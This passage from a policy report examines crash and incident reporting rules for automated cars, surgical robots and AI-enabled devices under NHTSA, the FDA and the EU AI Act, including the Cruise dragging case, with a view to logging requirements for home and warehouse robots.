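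The group would also exclude minor property damage, including all damage below $1,000. It argues that even a small bump can cost more than $1,000 on a car full of sensors. That is a good reason to raise the threshold, but it has little bearing on crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage. A company has to report those only if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. NHTSA deliberately kept this requirement because the automated car is more likely to have made a mistake in these crashes than in ones where somebody drove into it.

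The Alliance asks for a deadline of five business days instead of five calendar days, and for an engagement window of five seconds instead of 30. It presents the shorter window as the European standard, citing UN Regulation 171. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 480 feet in five seconds and more than half a mile in 30. NHTSA prefers the longer window because handing over control takes time and drivers can be confused about whether they or the car are in charge. It would keep the 30-second window for now, partly so that new reports remain comparable with old ones, but has invited more research.

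More fundamentally, the Alliance objects to running such a large system through an order instead of a regulation with full public comment. It would support a national database if states and cities could no longer impose their own reporting requirements.

Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, wants the order to continue but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. It objects in particular to companies blacking out parts of the narrative. It also worries that carmakers receiving no crash data from their vehicles may not know they have anything to report, even if they collect other data from those vehicles to improve their products.

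Consumer Reports gives the example of BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver-assistance system. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major accidents, found that Ford's data systems were not designed to transmit crash information. Ford learned about a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and about another in Philadelphia after a month, when the Board's investigators contacted it. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require companies to identify and report crashes if they have the technical ability to monitor their vehicles.

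NHTSA replied that notice can come from any source, and kept its definition of notice as it was. This does not really answer the objection, because even a broad definition doesn't cover a crash that nobody tells the company about. The agency does check police reports, news stories and complaints for crashes that companies failed to report. Incidents with home robots would often lead to no police report or news story, so a company's decision about which data to collect could matter even more.

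NHTSA also turned down requests to collect reports of near misses and successful automated interventions. It said that collecting them would increase the burden on companies, and that its 2025 changes focused on the kinds of reports that had been most useful in past investigations. It rejected independent verification of reports too, partly because checking would delay the information and partly because some of the proposals would have amounted to new design standards for vehicles.

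### Why the counts cannot rank companies

The order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so the public file can't show whether a company has more crashes because it drives more. Avride said in response to the 2026 investigation that its incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage. That may well be true, but nobody can check it from the required reports.

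NHTSA says the order doesn't require mileage because it is an early-warning system, and the agency can ask for mileage when it investigates. It argues that adding mileage to the routine reports would change the programme's focus and increase the burden. The extra work would presumably be small for a robotaxi operator, which needs to know its fleet's mileage anyway. Reporting mileage is harder for a carmaker whose privately owned cars send back little data, because the relevant figure is the distance driven with the Level 2 system switched on.

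The Alliance complains that the data are unsuitable for comparisons because they don't include mileage. None of its recommended changes would add mileage, although its members are the ones who could supply it.

Mileage data alone would not make companies' crash counts comparable, because companies learn about different shares of their own crashes. Suppose two carmakers sell equally safe Level 2 systems, their customers drive the same distance, and each has 100 reportable crashes in a year. If one learns of 90 through data from its cars and the other learns of 30 through complaints, the first will appear three times as dangerous, both in total and per mile. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with better data may report more crashes for this reason. It also says the order does not require a company to seek further details after its first report.

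Different reporting triggers also distort comparisons. NHTSA expects about 5,400 initial reports a year about automated driving systems and 3,700 about Level 2 systems, even though millions of vehicles have Level 2 systems. Companies have to report many minor collisions for automated cars that they don't have to report for Level 2 cars, and the operators of automated cars are more likely to know about collisions. Where the cars drive also matters, since a car encounters many more pedestrians per mile on a crowded city street than on a freeway.

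Robots will have similar problems. A fleet's operating hours are easy to count, but an hour spent folding towels in an empty room is not comparable with an hour spent carrying hot pans past a family. A useful denominator would have to be broken down by task and by whether people were nearby.

### What happened on October 2, 2023

After the crash, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how it had dealt with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise released their findings in January 2024.

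At about 9:30 p.m., a Cruise robotaxi with nobody inside and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light on Market Street. A pedestrian was crossing on the far side against the signal. She had passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her, threw her into the robotaxi's path and drove away. The robotaxi braked hard but had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 miles per hour when it struck her.

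It ran over her and stopped. Then it set off again with her underneath, reached 7.7 miles per hour and dragged her about 20 feet before stopping again. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after some collisions, so that they would not block traffic, but to stay where they were after a frontal collision. Exponent found that the software had the wrong position for the pedestrian at the moment of impact, so it classified the collision as a side impact and the car began to pull over.

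A camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify them as part of a person or track them. The car stopped the second time because the software detected a problem with the movement of a wheel, and it still had not recognised that someone was underneath. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have realised that some kind of impact had occurred and would have checked before driving on.

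### What Cruise told the authorities

Shortly after the crash, the car sent Cruise a 14-second video that ended before the car pulled over. Staff who had seen only this clip could honestly believe that a hit-and-run driver had thrown a pedestrian in front of their car, which had braked and stopped. Cruise gave journalists that account. A longer video that became available overnight showed the car dragging the pedestrian. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day, but Cruise did not correct what it had told the press.

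In the meetings on October 3, Cruise staff played or tried to play the longer video. They did not mention the dragging, apparently expecting the officials to notice it. In some meetings, a poor internet connection interrupted the video. The California Department of Motor Vehicles later said in its suspension order that the footage it saw that day had ended when the car first stopped, and that it had learned about the rest from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video.

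Under the version of the order then in force, Cruise had to send NHTSA one written report within a day and another within ten days. Cruise described the collision in both reports but did not mention that the car had moved again and dragged the woman, and a bad connection cannot explain that omission.

California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and the company halted its driverless cars across the country two days later. In November, it recalled 950 vehicles to change how their software responded to a collision. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million under a consent order with NHTSA and $112,500 to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services that use automated cars. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred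 prosecution agreement.

These fines total about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Losing permits and trust hurt Cruise much more than the fines, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The consent order with NHTSA also required Cruise to supply information that the standing order does not require from every company, including the size of its fleet, how much it operated and summaries of relevant software updates. The agency evidently thought exposure and provenance data were worth collecting when it had reason to distrust a company's reports.

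### Recording what happens after the first impact

In the Cruise case, the worst decision came after the collision. A recorder that saved only the seconds up to the first impact would have supported the company's original story, as the 14-second clip did. A robot's recorder should keep running until the robot has come to rest and a person has taken charge of it, because a second movement may do more harm than the first.

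The video alone would not have explained the dragging either. It shows the car hitting a woman, stopping and driving on, but not that the software had classified the impact as a side collision. Investigators needed the car's internal record of where it located the pedestrian, how it classified the impact and which response it selected. In the hot pan example, the equivalent log would show whether the robot detected contact with the hand, how it classified the hand, and whether the next action chunk came from the VLA or the safety controller had intervened. If the arm pulled back and spilled hot oil on the person, investigators would have to explain that movement separately.

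The current standing order only partly covers this. Its engagement window runs to the "conclusion of the crash", which it does not define. Companies have to update a field for the car's movement before the crash, but there is no matching field for its movement afterwards. The dragging would probably appear only in the narrative, which a company could ask NHTSA to withhold from the public.

The longer deadline introduced in 2025 would have made little difference to Cruise, whose staff knew about the dragging within hours. But the crash weakens one of NHTSA's arguments for the change, that companies contact it directly after noteworthy crashes. Cruise did so the next day but left out the most important fact, the dragging. The written report also mattered because it gave prosecutors a specific statement to compare with the video.

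### United Nations rules

Outside the United States, many countries must approve a vehicle design before it can be sold. UN Regulation 171, the source of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's five-second window, is part of this approval system. As the Alliance quotes it, a manufacturer must notify the authority that approved the vehicle "as soon as practical" about any safety-critical occurrence it becomes aware of, if the driver-assistance system was on at the time or within the previous five seconds. The regulation covers systems that require a person to watch the road, so it is weak support for using the same window for cars that drive themselves.

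A UN working party has spent five years preparing a global regulation for those cars. Its assessment method combines audits of the manufacturer and tests of the vehicle with in-service monitoring and reporting, in which the manufacturer keeps collecting safety data after the cars are on the road and reports to the authorities. Regulators can then check whether the safety case the manufacturer presented before approval holds up in ordinary traffic. NHTSA has no such document to compare with the crash reports it receives under its order, because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

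The UN's vehicle regulation forum announced on June 24, 2026, that it had approved the global regulation, with support from the United States, China, the EU, Japan, Canada and the UK. It also approved amendments to about 90 existing regulations to clarify how they apply to driverless vehicles. The vote does not change American law. Inside Global Tech notes that NHTSA would have to complete its own rulemaking before that could happen, and that the agency's brief, positive statement about the vote did not specify how much of the regulation it plans to adopt.

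## Surgical robots and reports of device malfunctions

NHTSA's order requires a report only after a crash, and OSHA's rule only after a death or a severe injury. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, requires companies that make surgical robots to report certain malfunctions even if nobody was hurt. The FDA publishes these reports, and researchers have used more than a decade of them to study how the robots fail.

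In most robotic operations, a surgeon teleoperates the arms from a console, so the robots in the older reports did not choose their own movements as a VLA does. Newer reports cover devices with learned components and show how well the reporting system handles machine learning.

### Who must report

A manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report a death, a serious injury or a reportable malfunction, under eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* The period starts when the company learns of the event from any source, which the FDA generally takes to mean when any employee learns of it. The limit is five work days if the company must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked in writing for faster reports. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* also covers importers and "user facilities", which include hospitals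 and nursing homes but not doctors' offices.

| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To FDA | To FDA | To FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | To FDA and manufacturer | To FDA and manufacturer | To manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital | To FDA and manufacturer | To manufacturer, or to FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty | 10 work days |

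Hospital staff are usually the first to see a malfunction, but the hospital doesn't have to report one that harmed nobody, so the manufacturer may never find out about it.

An injury is serious if it is life-threatening, causes permanent damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent damage. If the rule applied to the robot with the hot pan, a burn that needed a skin graft would probably count, but a blister would not. The rule also covers harm from poor design, bad labelling and user error, even if the device did not fail.

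A company that develops only the model might have no duty to report. The rule treats a component maker as a manufacturer only if its components are themselves medical devices, ready to be used as they are or after a practitioner adapts them to a patient. A VLA that a robot maker still has to fine-tune and build into its machine doesn't clearly fit that description.

### When a malfunction counts

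FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) defines a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications, which include every claim in its labelling, or otherwise perform as intended. A manufacturer must report a malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury, and any chance that is more than remote counts as likely. The manufacturer can't avoid reporting by arguing that the malfunction was a one-off, because the FDA presumes that a malfunction that has happened once will happen again.

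If a surgical robot's arm moves two centimetres without a command, the manufacturer has to report it even if the arm touches nothing, because the next time the arm might be beside an artery. The same reasoning would apply to a home robot that swings a hot pan and misses someone's face by ten centimetres.

Once a malfunction has killed or seriously injured someone, the manufacturer must report further cases of it, including harmless ones. This duty ends after two years without another death or serious injury, or earlier if the company has good data showing that the risk is remote. It also covers similar devices, so a company can't treat each unit as a separate case.

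A delay in surgery isn't reportable in itself, and a manufacturer doesn't have to report a mistake that was purely the user's if nobody died or was seriously injured. The exception for user error could cause problems with robots that take spoken instructions. If somebody tells a robot to "clear the table" without mentioning that a pan on it is hot, the company might blame a near miss on the user and not report it, even though a better robot would have checked.

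What a VLA is "intended" to do is also harder to define. A programmed arm malfunctions if it leaves its path, but a VLA has no fixed path. If the company promises in the manual that the robot will keep hot objects half a metre away from people, the swing is plainly a malfunction. If the company promises only "help around the house", it has more room to argue that the swing isn't one. The trigger would work better for robots whose makers had to state limits on speed, force and distance in advance.

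### What the form records

eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what information must I submit* lists the contents of a report. They include the patient's age and weight, the date and a description of the event, any environmental conditions that may have influenced it, and the device's brand, model and serial number. The manufacturer also states who was operating the device, whether it got the device back for examination, what it found and whether it took remedial action.

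Unlike an employer reporting to OSHA, the manufacturer must also investigate every event, evaluate its cause and explain any gaps in the report. It cannot force a hospital to return a robot, but the FDA expects it to investigate even without the device, for example by reviewing similar events and the device's manufacturing history. A report to the FDA, like one to the CPSC, is not an admission that the device was at fault.

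### What fourteen years of surgical reports contained

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) examines reports from 2000 to 2013 in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports. The researchers searched the device and manufacturer names for robotic systems and found 10,624 reports. They then used software with purpose-built dictionaries of complications, instruments and malfunctions to parse the written descriptions, and checked the results by hand.

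The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. The other 1,028 reports had no event type or were marked "Other". A rule limited to deaths and injuries would have covered about one report in seven. The labels were not fully reliable, since 160 reports filed as malfunctions or "Other" described some kind of injury to a patient.

The researchers identified five main kinds of failure, which overlap because one event could involve several.

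| Kind of failure | Reports | Filed as injuries | Filed as deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 |
| Electrical arcing, or burns and holes in instrument covers | 1,111 | 193 | 0 |
| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 52 | 2 |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 |
| Video or imaging problems | 275 | 18 | 0 |

Unintended operation is the category closest to a VLA making a dangerous movement. It includes uncontrolled movements and instruments switching themselves on or off, along with more routine problems such as the system not recognising an instrument. Only 54 of the 1,078 reports (5%) were filed as injuries or deaths, so without the malfunction trigger, engineers at other companies and outside researchers would have had about a twentieth of the evidence on this kind of failure. In 400 of the cases something had broken, often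 a cable, wire or tube, so uncommanded movements often had an ordinary mechanical cause. With a VLA, investigators would have to rule out such a cause before attributing the movement to the model.

Malfunctions that injured no one also disrupted operations. In 1,104 cases, the surgical team had to restart the system, switch to a non-robotic technique or reschedule the procedure. System errors and video problems made up only 7% of the reports but accounted for most of these interruptions.

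The researchers calculated rates using the annual number of American procedures, which they took from investor documents published by the manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical. Reports averaged about 550 per 100,000 procedures from 2004 to 2011, then reached about 1,000 in 2013. Deaths and injuries together stayed at around 83 per 100,000 from 2007 onwards.

Changes in reporting probably contributed a lot to the jump in total reports. In 2012 the manufacturer changed how it reported malfunctions, mostly broken instrument cables, and in early 2013 the FDA and the press raised concerns about robotic surgery. A broad reporting trigger leaves companies with more borderline cases to judge, so a change in one company's policy can look like a change in safety.

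Alemzadeh and colleagues also estimated 52.2 deaths per 100,000 procedures in heart, chest, head and neck surgery, compared with 5.7 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Operations in the first group are riskier anyway, and surgeons used robots less often for them, so the difference doesn't show that the robots were more dangerous there. The comparison is also valid only if companies missed or left out a similar share of events in every specialty.

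The researchers treat their figures as lower bounds because the database suffers from underreporting. Nearly half of the reports did not identify the type of surgery. Most of the reports of deaths contained little or no information about the cause, which severely limits what anyone can learn from those deaths.

### What has changed since 2013

Most of the device reports that the FDA receives each year are about malfunctions, according to one of its notices. Since August 2018, some manufacturers have been able to file quarterly summaries of malfunctions instead of individual reports. This saves work, but one summary can cover several malfunctions, so researchers can't directly compare the number of reports before and after the change.

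In March 2026 the FDA also launched a combined system for adverse events, which it planned to use in place of MAUDE, the public database, from May. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's note, says the new system doesn't change companies' duty to report. If the new system works for devices as it does for drugs, the public will get reports in close to real time, with records back to 1986 and tools for comparing products.

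The biggest change is that many medical devices now use AI. The FDA had authorised at least 1,357 of them by early 2026. Most do not move anything, but they raise some of the same problems as robots controlled by learned models, because their behaviour also comes from training data and can change with an update.

### Reports on devices with AI

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI-enabled devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. About 91% of the reports concerned malfunctions, compared with 77% for other devices. Two products, a laboratory instrument that identifies microbes and a home blood-glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the 943 reports. Their makers may have reported more diligently, or the products may have been used more.

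The reports were even less complete than those for other devices. The date of the event was missing from 32% of them, compared with 22% for devices in general, and 73% did not show whether the person who first reported the event was a health professional, compared with 43%. None gave the event's location. Companies could not always fill in the missing details. For example, the maker of the glucose monitor recorded that one user had refused to help its staff troubleshoot the device.

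Babic and colleagues also found reports whose labels seemed wrong. The maker of the glucose monitor filed two reports as deaths, although nothing in either indicated that the device was involved. A company that provided a heart analysis filed an injury report after the analysis gave a false negative and the patient later needed urgent care. It then found that an analyst, not the software, had made the mistake. The researchers consider that report misclassified, but their criticism is only partly fair. The FDA deliberately includes user error and asks for events to which a device may have contributed, because a company often can't know the cause within 30 days. The researchers suggest that someone independent investigate serious cases before a report is filed, which would make the reports more accurate but slower.

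A low count can also be misleading. A system that lets hospital staff monitor patients' heart rates remotely had only two reports, both for failing to send emergency alerts to the right people. Nobody was seriously harmed, but the same failure could kill someone.

Even a complete report may not reveal whether a learned component was involved. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* describes the international codes for device problems, which have 27 top-level categories. One category covers software problems in general, in both ordinary programs and AI systems. A failure in a surgical robot's conventional safety controller could therefore be put in the same category as an image misread by its learned model. Readers could distinguish the two only from the report's narrative, if the person who wrote it knew the difference.

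### The TruDi navigation system

*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) presents a Reuters investigation into TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The surgeon moves the instruments, so TruDi is not a robot, but a navigation error could have similar consequences in a machine that moved by itself. In 2021 TruDi's seller, Acclarent, announced that the software would use machine learning, including to calculate a path between two points in the patient's anatomy.

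In the roughly three years before that, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, including reports of injuries to at least ten people. Most of the injuries allegedly happened after TruDi gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, and both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed.

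The reports and lawsuits do not show that the AI caused the injuries. The reports are unconfirmed, and Reuters could not verify the claims in the lawsuits, which Acclarent denies. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, says there is no credible evidence of a link, and that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

The rise in reports is still large, from fewer than three a year to roughly 25. Greater use alone would explain it only if surgeons used the system about nine times as often. That is possible for a growing product, and publicity or a change in reporting practice could also have contributed. The public reports don't include the number of operations. To test the lawsuits' claim, an investigator would need that number, the software version used in each operation, and a record of whether the learned feature was on and what position it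 displayed. The investigator could then compare error rates with and without the feature.

Reuters also counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The real number of software faults could be higher, because a nurse who sees a wrong position on a screen can't tell whether a model, a sensor or a loose mount caused it. Sixteen reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. The company reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one, but it declined to explain fully what had happened in each case, and outsiders can't check its conclusion from the database.

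### Which version ran, and whether it drifted

The required fields do not include a software or model version. They do include a unique device identifier, and FDA's *Medical Device Reporting* says part of it identifies the "specific version or model" of a device. But the manufacturer takes this identifier from the label or package. A printed label doesn't change when a robot is updated over the network, so it may not show which model was running on the day of the accident. A company could choose to include the version in its narrative.

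*From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis in which 44.9% of authorised radiology devices with AI had received new software versions. If reports don't record the version, a regulator can't easily tell whether a cluster of failures began with an update. Avride's recall of automated cars, by contrast, depended on a precise version number.

A model can also get worse without an update when its surroundings change. Babic and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes, from concept drift, in which the same input comes to mean something different. A kitchen robot trained on metal pans would face covariate shift if the family bought glass ones. It would face concept drift if the family replaced a gas hob with an electric one, because a pan with no flame under it might now be hot.

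Neither of these happens on a particular date, so neither fits a form about one patient on one day. Babic and colleagues illustrate the problem with a device that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still be right, since it left a 20% chance of that. But if the device gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 are ill, its estimates are too high. Similarly, one clumsy grasp reveals little about a VLA, but a rise in clumsy grasps from one in 1,000 to one in 200 would be a serious warning.

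One proposal would have manufacturers file quarterly updates when they have significantly changed the training data or the conditions of use, and check whether similar patients get similar results. For a robot that receives a new model every week, each quarterly summary would cover about 13 versions. The summary would help regulators most if each incident report named the model version, so that they could match the report to the summary.

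### Whether other robots should have the same system

The malfunction trigger is the part of device reporting most worth copying. It produced most of the evidence on unintended movements of surgical instruments, and it applies whether or not anyone is hurt. If a robot swings a hot pan, whether it hits someone's hand is largely luck and has little to do with how dangerous the swing was.

The most obvious objection is underreporting. Trained hospital staff watch every operation, yet some malfunctions still go unreported. In a home, the only witness may be someone who doesn't think a dropped spoon is worth reporting. But a connected robot can automatically report unexpected contact and emergency stops to its manufacturer, which older surgical instruments often could not do. The exemption for hospitals would not be worth copying. A warehouse operator should at least have to tell the manufacturer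 when a robot arm lunges, even if nobody is in its path.

Event descriptions with too little detail are harder to fix. The duty to investigate helps, but a company can't examine data that nobody saved, and the FDA's list of fields doesn't require any recording from the device. A reporting system for robots that run on foundation models would therefore need to go beyond the FDA's rules here.

The lack of data on the number of procedures can be partly fixed. Alemzadeh and colleagues could calculate rates because one manufacturer published figures for its investors, but nobody should have to rely on investor disclosures. A robot maker could submit its fleet's operating hours and tasks alongside its malfunction reports.

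A broad trigger also produces many reports that people have to read. The FDA had a unit of about 40 AI specialists, and its scientists' work included testing whether a device's performance deteriorated over time. Current and former employees told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 left or lost their jobs in early 2025. The health department says it still applies the same rigorous standards and continues to recruit.

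Morgan Lewis warns that easier public access will bring more inquiries from plaintiffs' lawyers and more misreadings of unverified reports. Some misreadings are inevitable, as the TruDi figures show. But Alemzadeh and colleagues, Babic and colleagues, and Reuters all relied on public reports. Outsiders could not have done the same work with the confidential reports that makers of home robots send to the CPSC.

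## European Union rules for machines with AI

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a general duty to report serious harm involving high-risk AI, whatever kind of product contains it. In July 2026, before the duty had applied to any robot, EU lawmakers removed machinery from its direct scope. They told the European Commission, the EU's executive, to add an equivalent duty to the machine safety law by August 2028. Until then, a robot maker's reporting duties in Europe depend mostly on whether it sells the robot as a factory machine, a consumer product or a medical device.

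### What counts as a serious incident

Article 73 puts the reporting duty on the provider, the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it under its own name. For a robot, this is normally the robot maker, even if another firm trained the VLA. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty. A business that uses the robot is a deployer.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* explains the definition of a serious incident. The term means an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

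The guidance's examples of serious harm to health include a temporary loss of some bodily function, an injury that needs medical treatment to prevent such a loss, and a condition that requires a hospital stay. If the hot pan leaves a cook unable to use one hand for a week, the burn would probably qualify, even without a hospital stay. OSHA's rule would not cover that burn, and the FDA's might not either. But the list is only illustrative, and under the guidance, companies should also consider the scale and scope of the harm. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024), a paper written as the Act was being finalised, had already identified assessing this threshold uniformly as a key problem.

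According to the draft, property damage is serious if the item can no longer serve its purpose, and the loss should also exceed 5% of the purchase price. The gash that a Figure robot allegedly cut in a refrigerator door would probably not count, because the refrigerator presumably still kept food cold.

The definition covers only events that lead to harm, so a near miss, such as a pan passing ten centimetres from someone's face, is not a serious incident. The draft gives "unexpected system behaviour" as an example of a malfunction, but the provider has to report one only if it leads to one of the four results.

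Under the draft, the AI counts as having caused the harm if the harm probably would not have happened, in the form it did, without the incident or malfunction. The cause can be indirect. In one of the draft's examples, an AI system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on that reading and the patient receives the wrong treatment. A robot could cause harm in a similar way if it told someone that a hot pan was cool enough to touch.

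Whether an incident meets this test depends on what went wrong inside the robot. If the VLA sent a sensible command and a worn joint carried the pan too far, the AI system arguably did not malfunction, and Article 73 may not apply. The maker may need weeks to find the cause, but it can't wait that long to report, because a reasonable likelihood of a causal link is enough to require a report.

The draft excludes harm caused by unexpected user errors but includes harm from misuse that a company could reasonably foresee. A maker could easily foresee a vague request to "clear the table", so it would struggle to blame the burn on that request.

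### Deadlines and the duty to investigate

The European Commission's *Article 73* currently sets three reporting deadlines. Each runs from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

| Event | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement affecting people in several EU countries | 2 days |

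These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report immediately once it establishes a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The report goes to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident happened.

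Deployers who identify a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, which the draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within a day, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. OSHA's rule has no equivalent. Under the definitions in the European Union's *Article 73*, someone who uses an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer, so a family whose robot burns a guest at home has no duty to tell anyone.

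After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before it informs the authorities, it may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance interprets "altering" broadly, to include updating the software, replacing hardware or changing the configuration of a component involved in the incident, as well as overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files or sensor data.

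If a robot burns someone and its maker suspects the previous day's VLA update, the maker may want to restore the earlier version on every robot that night. It must inform the authorities first, but it does not need their permission. It would be wise to keep a copy of the suspect version and leave the robot that burned the person unchanged.

Automatic changes are a bigger threat to the evidence. A robot might overwrite its camera images within an hour, or install a scheduled update overnight, before anyone has told the maker about the burn. Article 73 restricts what a provider does in its investigation but does not require the robot to lock its data at the moment of contact.

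The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on these duties by August 2, 2025. The Commission missed that date and published a draft with a report template on September 26, open for comment until November 7 (European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025)). The template has five sections, including administrative information and data about the system, according to the law firm OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*). But no final version appears to have followed, since a page by Latvia's central bank that takes account of the July 2026 amendment still lists the guidance as a draft (Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial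 intelligence*).

### The AI Act's logs

The European Union's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records should help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its sale. The article does not require robots to save camera images, action chunks or joint positions. A maker could record every emergency stop and software error and claim to comply, even if nobody could use those records to work out why a robot's arm swung.

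The European Union's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. According to a guide by the software vendor Flux Point Studios, deployers have the same minimum, and providers must keep technical documentation for ten years. Three years after an accident, a company could therefore still have the model's technical documentation but no logs from the day of the accident.

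Keeping logs for six months is long enough for most investigations that begin promptly. For robots in homes, the harder problem is who controls the logs. If a robot stores its logs only in its own memory, the maker can argue that it doesn't control them. If that argument holds, nobody has a duty to keep the logs, because the owner isn't a deployer.

### What changed in July 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on July 27, 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI to December 2, 2027 for AI used for certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 kept its original start date of August 2, 2026, but this has little practical effect because the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not yet apply. Latvijas Banka therefore gives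 the later dates for incident reports too.

In the more important change for robots, the European Union moved the Machinery Regulation, its law on machine safety, from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the AI Act's list of EU product laws. The Act applies alongside the laws in Section A, which include those on toys, lifts and medical devices. For products under the laws in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and any requirements for AI have to come from the product law itself. Article 73 is not one of the articles that apply to Section B products, so the draft guidance is now wrong to name machinery as a product that Article 73 covers.

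The official reason was to avoid overlap between the two laws. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a note by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, explains that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments for an AI safety component and the complete machine.

In return, the Commission has to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. They have to reflect the AI Act's design requirements for high-risk systems, which include automatic logging, and four other articles:

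- Article 17, on quality management;
- Article 19, on keeping logs;
- Article 72, on monitoring products after their sale;
- Article 73, on serious incidents.

The Commission will do this through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers given to it by the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The Parliament or the governments can block an act within two months, or four if either asks for an extension. The acts have to apply by August 2, 2028, so the Commission needs to finish them by early that year to leave time for an extension. No draft appears to be public yet.

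This arrangement could weaken the result because Annex III contains requirements for how companies design and build machines. A duty to log data fits there easily, but a duty to telephone an authority within ten days of a death is about what a company does afterwards. The Commission will have to word the reporting duty as a design requirement, and manufacturers may dispute how far it can go.

The list of articles also leaves out two that matter for robots. Article 26 requires deployers to tell the provider about serious incidents. Without an equivalent, a robot maker may have to report accidents that factories and warehouses have no duty to tell it about. Article 25, as amended, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its AI model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Breaking this rule can now lead to a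 fine. A robot maker that licenses a VLA would need such an agreement to find out what had changed in an update. The Commission may still be able to add something similar, because it has to ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, but the amendment doesn't specifically require it.

### Records under the Machinery Regulation

The amendment did not delay the Machinery Regulation. Intertek, a testing and certification company, stresses in its note *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* that the regulation replaces an older directive on January 20, 2027. From then on, the regulation's Annex III will require two kinds of record, whatever happens to the delegated acts.

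The first is a log of interventions in the machine and of each version of its safety software uploaded after sale. The log must remain available for five years after each upload. It provides good provenance data, but its value for a VLA depends on what counts as safety software. If a separate safety controller handles all protection, the maker could log every version of that controller and none of the VLA. Annex III separately requires machines to collect evidence of changes to their installed software, so a VLA update should at least leave evidence of a change, though that is much less useful than a record of the exact version.

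The other record contains data on safety-related decisions by software that performs a safety function. It applies to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", and the data must be kept for one year after collection. In a robot, the data might show that the software detected a hand, classified the distance as safe and allowed the arm to continue. An investigator would find this more useful than anything in OSHA's summaries or on the FDA's form.

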